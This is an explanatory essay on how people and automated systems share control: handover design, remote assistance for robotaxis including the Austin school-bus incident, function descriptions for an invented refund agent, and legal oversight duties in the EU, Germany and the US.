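
Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, list four requirements for people who work together:

- They agree to work together, often without saying so. Anyone who wants to drop out must tell the others.
- They can predict one another's actions well enough to plan their own.
- They can redirect one another when conditions or priorities change.
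- They maintain *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions that they share and use to understand each other's messages.

People have to work to establish common ground even when they share a display, because others may not have taken in what it shows. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he phoned to ask.

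Machines are often hard to predict. Klein and colleagues cite research on airliners' flight management systems, which sometimes left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. A machine that adapts to its user can make this worse, because the user has to keep up with its changes. AI agents can now describe their plans in ordinary language, which helps if they follow those plans.

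Coactive design, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues set out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, starts from how people and machines depend on each other. Designers who use it check, for each part of a task, whether each party can see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and redirect it. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already argued that designers must build systems from the beginning so that each party can see and redirect what the other is doing.

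An interdependence table applies the questions to one function at a time. Here is an invented example, in which roadworks close a robotaxi's lane and a worker is directing traffic by hand:

| Function | Who does it | What the other must see | What the other must predict | How the other can redirect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise that the lane is closed | Car | Agent sees the camera picture and what the car has identified | Agent knows the car will stop before the cones | Agent corrects a mistaken label |
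| Judge whether the worker is waving the car through | Remote agent | Car receives a clear answer, or "can't tell" | Car allows for the usual time to answer | Car withdraws the question if the lane opens |
| Drive round the cones | Car | Agent sees the planned path | Agent knows the car will give way to oncoming traffic | Agent suggests another path or tells the car to wait |

Each cell is something a designer has to provide. For example, if the camera picture is too poor to show the worker's hands, the agent can't perform the second function, however well trained they are. The firm then needs a better camera, a person at the scene, or a car that can interpret the gesture on its own.

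### A handover, step by step

A handover can go wrong even if both parties can do the task. Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 60 mph while the person in the driver's seat reads a newspaper. The car detects that its lane ends ahead and that it can't handle the merge. A complete handover has seven steps:

1. *Notice*: the car signals that it needs the driver.
2. *Reason*: the lane ends at roadworks.
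3. *Current state*: the car is doing 60 mph, with a lorry alongside.
4. *Time left*: the car can continue for another 40 seconds.
5. *Options*: the driver can take over, or the car can pull into a lay-by.
6. *Acceptance*: the driver takes the wheel and confirms, and the car shows that the driver is now in control.
7. *If nobody accepts*: the car pulls into the lay-by by itself.

The driver has less than the full 40 seconds, because the car needs some of that time to pull in if the driver doesn't take over. If pulling in takes 10 seconds, the driver has 30. In that time they must notice the signal, put down the newspaper, look at the road, understand what is happening and start to steer. Suppose this takes most drivers 15 seconds but takes one in 20 more than 30. The car then has to pull in by itself in one handover out of 20, so designers need to know how long the slowest drivers take as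 well as the average.

A driver could also grab the wheel within two seconds and still not be ready to drive, because they don't know about the lorry. A car that treats a hand on the wheel as acceptance may therefore give up control too early.

Explicit acceptance prevents a gap in which nobody is in control. Palanque's *A Groupware and Automation Design Perspective on HumanS-AutomationS Teaming* treats the transfer of control separately from authority, partly because one party can release control without settling who takes it next. The same risk arises when a person hands control to a machine. A driver who presses a button and lets go of the wheel needs to know whether the car has started to steer. Klein and colleagues point out that people in noisy or confusing places solve this problem with set phrases such as "roger that".

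The last step matters most when the person is far away, since the connection may fail. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that if a remote specialist doesn't answer, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway. But stopping can also cause problems, as it did during the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers.

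### Charting who controls what

A list of steps doesn't show whether a message suits the decision that the person has to make. The Joint Control Framework, which Lundberg and Johansson (2020) describe in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and ... control systems*, was designed for this kind of analysis. It divides control into six levels, shown here with an invented example of a taxi that meets a school bus:

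| Level | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | Children are boarding a school bus |
| 5. Effects | The overall goals | Complete the trip without hurting anyone |
| 4. Values | Trade-offs between goals | Safety matters more than a minute's delay |
| 3. Generic | General plans | Stop, wait for the signals to end, drive on |
| 2. Implementations | The plan fitted to this place and moment | Stop in this lane, short of the bus |
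| 1. Physical | Objects and movements | Red lights, stop arms, brakes |

The analyst draws the levels as six parallel lines, like a musical score, with time running from left to right. Marks on the lines show when and at which level a person or machine perceives, decides or acts.

Lundberg and Johansson chart how an air traffic controller clears an aircraft to land. The controller reads the aircraft's position on the radar at level 1, the lowest level, and recognises at level 6 that it is ready to land. The controller then checks the wind and looks along the runway before giving the clearance. The controller gets all the information at level 1 and has to work out everything at the higher levels.

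Their second chart shows a design for managing drones over a city. At level 4, a map shows the operator how congested each area is. The operator sets a limit at the same level, and the automation enforces it by refusing some take-offs. Without the map, the operator would have to judge congestion from the positions of individual drones. But an operator who doubts the map has to find out which drones it is based on. A good display therefore shows information at the level of the decision and lets the person look at lower levels when necessary.

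The framework helps designers find mismatches, but it doesn't measure how much harm a mismatch does. Lundberg and Johansson say they have not yet tested it in a complete design project or measured how much work it takes to use.

### Asking before the machine reaches its limit

*Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, uses the framework to plan how automation should ask for help. In this design, the automation consults a person while it still has an acceptable solution of its own, rather than sounding an alarm only after it has failed.

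One example comes from a future air traffic system in which automation keeps aircraft apart while a controller sets goals and plans. Two aircraft are on course to pass within five nautical miles of each other, which is too close. The most efficient solution is to turn one of them slightly to the right, but this would take it 1.7 miles closer to the neighbouring sector than the rules allow. A left turn is permitted but takes longer. A controller could ask the neighbouring sector for an exception, but the automation has no authority to ask for one.

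The consultation has four steps:

1. The automation identifies that it needs the controller.
2. It works out whether to ask, when, and in what form.
3. The controller reads the question and responds.
4. The automation carries out a solution based on the response.

The form of a question affects how much work the controller must do to answer it. In this design, the automation asks whether the aircraft may fly 1.7 miles closer to the neighbouring sector than the rules allow, and reports that it has found no conflicting traffic there. The controller only has to decide whether the exception is worth requesting. If the automation asked whether to turn the aircraft left or right, the controller would have to study the traffic to find out what the problem was.

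The automation has a limited time in which to ask a controller a question. Suppose it needs an answer from an air traffic controller by 10:10, the controller must always have at least two minutes to think, and the controller has asked not to get questions more than eight minutes ahead. The automation can then ask at any time from 10:02 to 10:08. It chooses a moment when the controller isn't busy, using information such as eye tracking and the controller's recent actions on the system. If there is no such moment, or the controller doesn't answer, it turns the aircraft left, which makes the flight a little longer but puts nobody in danger.

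This only works when the second-best solution is safe, so Nylin and colleagues limit the design to non-critical situations and leave emergencies to alarms and back-up systems. The automation must also detect when it reaches its limits, which not every machine can do. The only evidence so far is one scripted simulator scenario, which shows how the parts fit together but not whether real controllers would answer faster or make fewer mistakes.

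### Giving advice and driving remotely

Robotaxi companies already exchange messages like these every day, though most of their staff only advise the cars. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice to a car that keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates from a distance.

The companies' letters to Senator Markey show how they apply this distinction. Motional wrote that its cars typically stop or slow down, then send an agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or change. Zoox's staff can see what the car senses and what it plans to do, which covers two of the three questions in coactive design. Tesla's staff can drive a car directly, but only as a last resort and starting from a standstill. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but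 had never used it outside training.

The distinction matters because messages take time to travel. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected these one-way delays, in milliseconds (thousandths of a second):

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, agents in the Philippines | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
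| Motional | 300 from car to person, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |

A remote driver sees the picture late, and the car receives the driver's command late. With Motional's figures, the two delays would total 380 milliseconds. At 30 mph, a car travels about 5 metres in that time, before counting the driver's reaction time. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph it travels 1.7 metres, and at 2 mph about 34 centimetres. Low speed limits therefore remove most of the danger from these delays.

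The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance, and it criticises the companies for each choosing their own limit.

For advice, however, the time a person takes to answer matters much more than the connection delay. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission. If the whole exchange takes five seconds, moving the agent from the Philippines to the United States would save about 0.2 seconds. A standard for remote assistance would do more good if it limited how old the information behind an answer can be when the car acts on it, because a street can change a lot in five seconds.

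### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies told the senator that their cars would ignore unsafe advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, shows why a car can't always do that. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes the incident in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

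At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

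In the Joint Control Framework, the question was about objects at level 1, but the answer changed the frame at level 6. Once the car stopped treating the scene as a school bus picking up children, it had no reason to wait.

A car can reject advice that conflicts with what it detects. In an example from Waymo, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. But this safeguard is weakest when a car needs help with something it can't identify, because it has much less to check the answer against. These are also the cases in which the person's answer matters most.

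The senator's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff doesn't explain this error. A short delay also seems an unlikely cause, because if the stop arms were out the whole time, as the NTSB's account suggests, a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown them. The account doesn't explain why the agent answered "No", and the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause when the account appeared in March.

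A wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting a little longer, whereas the wrong "No" sent it past a bus that children were boarding. A car that has already stopped could therefore stay where it is until a second agent confirms the "No".

Suppose a fleet sends 1,000 such questions a week about buses that do have active signals, and agents wrongly answer "No" to one in 500. Two cars a week would pass a bus illegally. If two agents had to agree and their mistakes were independent, an illegal pass would happen about once in five years. At 10 seconds each, the second answers would take less than three hours a week. The real benefit would be smaller, because a poor picture could mislead both agents.

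Better answers from agents would solve only part of the problem. Waymo had already recalled its software because cars that had stopped or were stopping for school buses sometimes moved off too early. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the road safety regulator, that the cars sometimes calculated that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and moved to get out of its way. Waymo finished installing a correction on November 17, 2025, eight weeks before the incident in Austin.

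Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator is reviewing whether that correction was adequate. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. The report doesn't give the number that involved a remote agent, so the January case is good evidence that wrong advice can defeat a car's safeguards, but not that it usually causes these violations.

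### How much communication is too much?

The second agent in that example is worth the extra effort because the question is rare and important. If cars asked two people about every parked van, the work would soon outweigh the benefit. Klein and colleagues see limiting the effort of coordination as part of the agreement to work together, since every signal takes somebody's time and energy.

Suppose a machine saves an office worker an hour a day. Answering each of its questions takes the worker one minute, and returning to their other work takes two more, so 20 questions a day use up the hour saved. The answers may also get worse. In Anthropic's test of a coding agent, people were less likely to refuse a dangerous command after they had dealt with many other requests.

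Too little communication is also a problem, because it slows takeovers. Suppose a machine gives its supervisor a 10-second update every 10 minutes, or eight minutes of updates over an eight-hour shift. With the updates, the supervisor needs one minute to understand the situation before taking over, instead of five. The updates save time overall if there are more than two takeovers per shift. They may be worth having even if takeovers are much rarer, because the supervisor may not have five minutes in an emergency.

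Designers usually seek the right balance with a fixed threshold, such as an alarm that sounds when a measurement passes a set value. Klein and colleagues object that a threshold that ignores context will usually trigger too early or too late. Nylin and colleagues' design accounts for context by checking how busy the person is, but it has to measure that accurately.

A machine can also request help before it is clear that it needs any. Waymo says that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before an agent replies. Asking early saves time when the car does need help, because an agent is already looking at the problem, but it can also occupy agents with questions that no longer matter. Suppose a car is uncertain 100 times and resolves 80 of those cases itself within five seconds. If it waited five seconds before asking, it would send 20 requests instead of 100, but those 20 answers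 would each arrive five seconds later. Waiting therefore makes more sense when a car is parked safely than when it is blocking a junction.

The best way to reduce communication between machines and people is to improve the machines so that they need less help. Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding objects. Since these figures are shares, the change in the total depends on how many other interactions there were. If that number stayed the same, the total would have fallen by nearly 90 per cent. If it rose, the total would have fallen less.

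## How should an organisation describe functions that machines have taken over?

A machine can send a request for help to the right person only if its owner has decided who that person is. Most organisations decide this by job title, which is a short name for a set of functions. A taxi passenger, for example, can ask "the driver" to clean the seat, explain the fare or report an accident, because one person does all three. When a machine takes over some of these functions, other people have to do the rest, and the old title no longer shows who they are.

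### One driver, six functions

In their 2023 study, Kaplan and colleagues listed nine functions of a taxi service and recorded who performs each one. In an ordinary taxi company, the driver performs six of them:

| The driver's function | Who does it in a robotaxi service |
|---|---|
| Driving | The car |
| Collecting the fare | An app |
| Answering passengers' questions | A remote assistant and an app |
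| Cleaning, refuelling and starting up the vehicle | A service technician |
| Dealing with accidents and other incidents | A field support agent |
| Helping passengers inside the vehicle | Nobody |

The car takes over only the driving. The last row includes helping passengers with disabilities and settling quarrels between people who share a ride. Some robotaxis have automatic ramps, but one expert told Kaplan and colleagues that very little technology replaces "the people helping people part" of the job. A company that just replaced "driver" with "car" on its staff chart could drop this function without anyone deciding to.

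A job title can also stay the same while the work changes. Boy (2020), in *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years*, describes how technical crews on transoceanic flights shrank from five people to two between the 1950s and the 1980s, as new equipment replaced the radio navigator, the navigator and the flight engineer. The flight engineer's functions went partly to the aircraft's electronics and partly to the captain and first officer. Those two kept their titles but spent less time controlling the aircraft's path and more time managing the systems that controlled it.

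A firm needs a list of functions as well as a list of job titles, because inventing new titles helps only a little. The Robot Report, a trade publication, notes that teleoperators, field technicians and data capture specialists don't fit neatly into traditional job families because they work somewhere between engineering and operations. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman considers the usual choice between "assistant" and "driver" too simple for robotaxis. He lists six roles: operator, supervisor, decision-maker, responder, standby and maintainer. Each can be on site or remote, which makes 12 combinations, and one employee might fill several of them in a single shift.

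### Three patterns of role change

Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026), in *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, used government data on occupations, direct observations, interviews and archival documents to examine how taxi automation rearranges these bundles. They found that AI led companies to "rebundle" tasks throughout the service, including those unrelated to driving. Roles changed in three ways, which they call distributing, consolidating and scaffolding.

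The examples below come from the 2023 study. Matching them to the three patterns is an interpretation based on the patterns' names:

- *Distributing* splits one role's functions among several performers, as when the driver's work goes to a car, an app, a technician, a remote assistant and a field agent.
- *Consolidating* gathers several functions into one role. A remote assistant may advise the car, answer passengers' questions and remind them to fasten their seatbelts. Some cities also require companies to keep an assistant available to answer calls from the emergency services.
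- *Scaffolding* uses people to support a system that isn't yet ready to work without them. Apps now match most robotaxis to passengers, but some companies still employ dispatchers to spread the cars around the city, so that customers wait no more than 10 to 15 minutes.

Each pattern can cause a different problem. When a firm distributes a role, it can lose a function between the new performers, as with help inside the vehicle. When it consolidates roles, two urgent functions can compete for the same person's attention. A remote assistant might be calming a frightened passenger when another car needs clearance to cross a junction, so the firm has to decide in advance which comes first. With scaffolding, the firm has to decide when to remove the support. Kaplan and colleagues expected the need for human dispatchers to decline as services became more stable. A company that is expanding into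 new areas may need them for longer, so a date for reviewing the role is more useful than a permanent job description.

The patterns also matter to people who forecast job losses. Some earlier studies classified occupations as threatened or safe according to whether driving was their main activity. That method leaves out the technician and the remote assistant, whose jobs are created when driving is automated.

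### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to approve refunds and also has a clerk who is "responsible for refunds". That phrase could mean that the clerk knows how to judge a refund, may approve one, actually decides each one, or takes the blame for mistakes. When the clerk did the whole job, it meant all four. Once the agent does most of the approving, the four can come apart. Research on cars that share the driving with a person gives each of them its own term:

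- *Ability* is having what it takes to perform a function, including skill, time and tools.
- *Authority* is being allowed to perform it.
- *Control* is actually influencing what happens.
- *Responsibility* is having a duty to see that it goes well, and answering for it afterwards.

Ability and authority make control possible but don't guarantee it, because somebody still has to act. The same research proposes a rule for dividing work between people and machines:

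$$\text{responsibility} \le \text{authority} \le \text{ability}$$

The symbols compare the range of decisions that each term covers. Nobody should answer for decisions they weren't allowed to make, and nobody should have authority over decisions they can't handle. Checking a function against this rule, and asking who is in control of it, can expose several mismatches:

| Mismatch | In the refund example | A possible remedy |
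|---|---|---|
| Responsibility without ability | The clerk answers for 900 approvals a week but has time to read 50 | Make the manager who chose this arrangement answer for it |
| Responsibility without authority | The clerk notices a wrong refund but may not stop it | Let the clerk stop payments |
| Authority without ability | The agent may approve claims for damaged goods but can't judge photographs | Send those claims to the clerk |
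| Nobody in control | The clerk assumes that the agent looks for repeat claims, but nobody programmed it to | Give one of them that function |
| Two in control | The clerk and the agent each pay the same refund | Lock a request while either is working on it |

The rule still holds when an agent is able to do more than it is authorised to do. An agent may be technically able to pay out $5,000 when the shop allows it only $100, and that gap is a useful safeguard.

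A machine can have ability, authority and control, but it can't pay compensation or lose its job, so responsibility falls on the people and organisations behind it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A function description that names "the AI" as responsible therefore, in practice, doesn't identify who is responsible.

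Authority to perform a function also differs from authority to change who performs it. HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars, normally let only the driver switch between degrees of automation, while the car could suggest a switch. In an emergency, the car could brake by itself if the driver had no time to react. The driver could still override it, although a driver too slow to brake is probably also too slow to judge whether the braking is wrong. The designers accepted this mismatch between authority and ability because the law required it. A firm may keep a mismatch for similar reasons, but it should record them so that a later manager doesn't mistake a legal requirement for an oversight.

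### A complete description: approving refunds

Here is a function description for the invented shop. The shop receives 1,000 refund requests a week. The agent approves 900 and passes the other 100 to the clerk.

| Entry | Description |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay refunds to customers who are entitled to them within two days, and don't pay false claims |
| Performer | The refund agent |
| Operating conditions | Card payments for orders placed on the shop's own website in the past 60 days. No claims for injury or damage to property |
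| Limits of authority | The agent may approve up to $100 per request and $200 per customer in 90 days. It may not refuse a request |
| Whom the agent asks | The refunds clerk on duty, who replies within four working hours. Until then the agent pays nothing and tells the customer about the delay |
| Who checks | The clerk reads 50 randomly chosen approvals a week and reports the number of errors |
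| Who answers for errors | The head of customer service |
| Who may change the limits | The head of customer service, with the finance department's agreement |
| Records | The request, the evidence, the decision, the agent's version and the name of anyone who took part, for two years |
| Return to people | The clerk or any shift manager may switch the agent off. Requests then go to the clerk and three trained members of the phone team, oldest first |

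The purpose comes first in the entry because it defines the intended outcome. If the entry read only "process refunds quickly", an agent that immediately paid every claim, including invalid ones, would satisfy it.

Without the limit per customer, somebody could get around the $100 limit by splitting a $400 claim into four requests, and the clerk would never see them. Even with both limits, 900 approvals of up to $100 each could cost the shop $90,000 in a week, so the finance department may also want a limit on the weekly total. The agent is not allowed to refuse requests, because a customer who loses money unfairly is harder to compensate than one who waits four hours.

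The entry on checking can easily mislead, because the clerk's check won't stop most wrong payments. Suppose 2 per cent of the agent's approvals, or 18 a week, are wrong. The clerk reads one approval in 18, so finds about one of those errors a week. Over a few months, the clerk can still tell from these checks whether the agent is getting worse. The clerk therefore reports errors, and the head of customer service, who can change the limits or pay for more checking, is accountable for them.

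Returning the function to people takes more planning than the other entries. If a request takes four minutes and a check takes three, the clerk normally spends 400 minutes a week on requests and 150 on checks, or about nine hours in total. With the agent off, people have to decide all 1,000 requests, which takes about 67 hours. A clerk working alone for 40 hours a week would fall about 27 hours further behind each week. The right to switch the agent off is of little use if nobody else can do the work, so the description names three trained colleagues. They will also need some practice, since they may not have judged a refund for a year.

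### Who needs which part

Hardly anyone needs the whole table. The clerk needs the operating conditions, the limits and the instructions for taking over, because these determine what work the clerk receives. A new clerk who doesn't know that the agent handles only recent card payments can't tell an ordinary referral from a fault.

The head of customer service needs to know the error rate and the hours people spend on the work, and needs the power to change the limits. Without those figures, a manager can see that the agent approved 900 requests but not whether it should have approved them. The phone team's manager also has to know that the work may return to people, since that could take three staff away without warning.

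Other departments need to know what the agent will require of them. If it pays a refund as soon as the warehouse marks a parcel as returned, a warehouse worker who marks parcels before opening them is now part of the refund process. In *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) suggest treating the allocation of a function as a "contract" between whoever performs it and those it affects. Under such a contract, the shop would ask the warehouse before connecting the agent to the returns list.

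Baber and colleagues also score each member of a team twice for every function, as a performer and as a supporter:

| Score | As a performer | As a supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Can do it without help | Can make the performer more efficient |
| 2 | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Can make the performer more reliable |
| 1 | Can do part of it and needs support | Must help for the function to succeed |
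| 0 | Can't do it | Can't help |

The refund agent might score 2 on small refunds, where the clerk's help would improve reliability, and 1 on damaged goods, where that help would be essential. The scores show this dependence on the clerk, which a single name in the "performer" column would hide. So far, Baber and colleagues have illustrated their approach only in a simulation of four software agents exploring a maze.

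Customers need to know that an AI may decide their request, how long the decision should take and how to reach a person. They don't need the exact limits, which would help anyone planning a false claim. Regulators and auditors need the limits, the records and the name of whoever is responsible for errors. They also need old versions of the description, because a refund from last March has to be judged by the rules in force then.

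### Descriptions that machines can read

Software increasingly has to identify what machines can do. In Industrie 4.0, the German programme for connecting factory equipment, engineers distinguish a *capability* from a *skill*. A capability describes an effect, such as drilling holes 5 to 12 millimetres wide and up to 40 millimetres deep in aluminium, without specifying how to achieve it. A skill is the program that produces the effect on a particular machine, together with the settings it accepts and the signals it returns.

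Suppose a part needs a hole 10 millimetres wide and 30 deep. Scheduling software, at level 3 in IEC 62264, compares this requirement with each machine's published capabilities. It rules out a machine that can only drill holes up to 8 millimetres wide, chooses one that can drill up to 12, and starts that machine's drilling skill with the required width and depth. If the machine breaks down, the software can search for another with the same capability, even if the second machine's skill works differently. Engineers can store these descriptions in an *asset administration shell*, a standard digital record for a piece of equipment. They can also describe a *service*, which adds commercial details such as price and delivery time.

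AI agents can publish similar profiles. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, an agent has an "agent card", a small file that other software can read. The card lists the agent's name, address, provider and skills, the formats it accepts, and how other software can prove its identity to the agent. A customer's AI assistant could read the refund agent's card, find a skill called "request a refund" and send the order number in the right format.

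These profiles mostly describe what a machine can do. The card's basic fields include the provider but not a spending limit, the clerk on duty or the manager responsible for errors, although developers can add extensions. A published skill is only the provider's claim, so another firm may want to test it before relying on it.

Two agents may also interpret the same word differently. In Baber and colleagues' maze, a red square is a token to collect for one agent and a trap for another, so a message about a red square needs translating. Similarly, "refund" could mean cash to a customer's assistant and store credit to the shop's agent. The publisher has to define such terms in the profile, or the agents can complete a transaction that neither owner wanted.

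Some entries in a function description work best as settings in other software. For example, if the shop's payment system rejects any refund over $100 that a clerk hasn't approved, the limit holds even when the agent makes a mistake or a customer tricks it. No setting can make the head of customer service answer for errors, so a person still has to accept that responsibility.

### What the law requires organisations to write down

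The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest duty to assign people to oversee AI. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including many that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires the developers of these systems, called providers, to design each one so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

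The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support those people. In the terms used for the refund clerk, this covers ability and authority, while most of the legal duties stay with the organisation. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell workers before using such a system on them. They must stop using the system if they have reason to think that, even when used as instructed, it may present a risk as the Act defines it.

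For one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm each match separately before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these duties applied in December 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2, 2030. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, legislators postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April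 and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026.

The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because ordinary shop refunds aren't on the Act's list. The firm would still be wise to record why it thinks so. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that most teams have opinions about their system's classification but few have a written decision.

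German law creates a post for driverless vehicles, the *technical supervisor*. The Road Traffic Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz (the federal justice ministry), allows these vehicles to drive themselves in approved areas, but each must have a supervisor who can switch it off and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The law firm Luther's newsletter, *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*, explains that the law came into force on July 28, 2021, and that the supervisor must be a human being rather than a company.

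The supervisor shares responsibility with the manufacturer and the vehicle's keeper. An ordinance reproduced by Verkehrslexikon sets separate requirements for each of them. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, point out that the Act places responsibility mainly on keepers, and that a private owner could hardly meet its demands. A research paper from the German parliament, the Bundestag (2026), discusses the supervisor as a new party who could be held liable, so an injured person may have more than one party to pursue.

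Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, asked legislators in its February 2026 position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* to let a company, as well as a person, act as technical supervisor. This could suit a fleet in which any free helper answers any car, because the company wouldn't have to show which employee was supervising each car at each moment. But an investigator would want that record after a crash, so the law could still require companies to log who answered.

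In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation rules requires each small-drone flight to have a *remote pilot in command*, who is directly responsible for the flight, has final authority over it and must be able to direct the drone so that it complies with the rules. On paper, then, the same person has the responsibility, the authority and the ability to control the flight. The drawback is that fan-out, the number of drones one pilot may look after at a time, is limited to one unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver.

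In August 2025, the agency proposed a different division of responsibility for drones that fly out of their operators' sight. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of a company's flights as a whole, while flight coordinators would oversee the flights themselves and intervene when necessary. The refund shop has a similar division, with the head of customer service responsible for the system and the clerk handling individual cases.

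| Rules | Human role | What the person must be able to do | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People assigned to oversight | Understand, override and stop the system | The provider and the deployer |
| German Road Traffic Act | Technical supervisor | Approve manoeuvres and switch the vehicle off | Mainly the keeper, with separate duties for the supervisor and manufacturer |
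| US Part 107 | Remote pilot in command | Direct the drone so that it follows the rules | The remote pilot |

All three require a human with certain powers, but only the drone rule limits how many other things that person may be doing. Naming an overseer is therefore easier than ensuring that the overseer has real control.

### Do written descriptions change what people do?

There is little evidence that better function descriptions help. Boy distinguishes a task, which an organisation prescribes, from an activity, which is what people actually do. A function description covers only the task. In the automation bias test, for example, the pilots who shut down an engine already knew that a fire warning alone was no reason to do so, so a better description might not have helped them.

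Organisations also drop written allocations that don't fit the work, as several airlines did with their policies on levels of automation. Others may write them mainly for show. The IAPP article gives one practitioner's impression that teams asked to prove human oversight tend to point to an organisation chart. Such a chart can't show whether anybody has the time or authority to overrule a machine.

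The case for clear descriptions rests mainly on what can happen without them. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Boy explains that TCAS moved authority from controllers on the ground to a machine on board. In 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb, but a controller told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The other crew followed their own TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

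Boy attributes the collision to wrong use of TCAS. German investigators also found that the rules for using it were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules have since made clear that pilots should follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it. The accident shows how dangerous it is to leave authority unclear when a machine takes over a function. It can't show how often a clear rule changes what people do, because nobody knows whether this crew would have followed one.

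Poor incentives can also make a good description ineffective. The Robot Report notes that judging people on speed alone can make robot operations worse. If the shop judges the clerk by requests closed per hour, the clerk has a reason to skim the 50 weekly checks, whatever the document requires.

Writing a description takes time too. Suppose it takes ten hours, plus two hours a month to keep it up to date, or 34 hours in the first year. The description saves time only if people who don't know who decides something consult it instead of asking a colleague. If it saves them ten minutes each time, about four such cases a week would make up for the 34 hours over that year.

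A large company could test this cheaply. It could give a function description to a random 20 of 40 teams that work with similar agents, then send all 40 the same test cases, some of them beyond the agents' authority. It would count how many of those cases reached the right person and how long that took. It would repeat the test six months later, when some staff have left and parts of the description may be out of date.

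## How little can a person do and still be in control?

In the invented refund shop, the clerk spends 150 minutes a week checking refunds that the AI agent has already paid, so even careful checking comes too late to stop the payments. The head of customer service could lower the agent's limit from $100 to $50 in about a minute. If a third of the agent's 900 weekly approvals are for more than $50, people would then make those 300 decisions a week instead of the agent.

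The clerk works harder, but the head of customer service has more control. Control depends on how much the outcome would change if the person chose differently, and a choice that changes a lot can take little time to make. Such a choice can also make work for somebody else. The 300 extra requests, at four minutes each, would take 20 hours a week.

### What makes control "meaningful"

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), a campaign group called Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks. The word "meaningful" excludes control in name only, such as a soldier pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Governments still haven't agreed on a definition.

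The most influential philosophical account comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is truly their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors when a neighbour needs rescuing fails the first condition, and someone who acts after brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended both conditions to people who act through machines:

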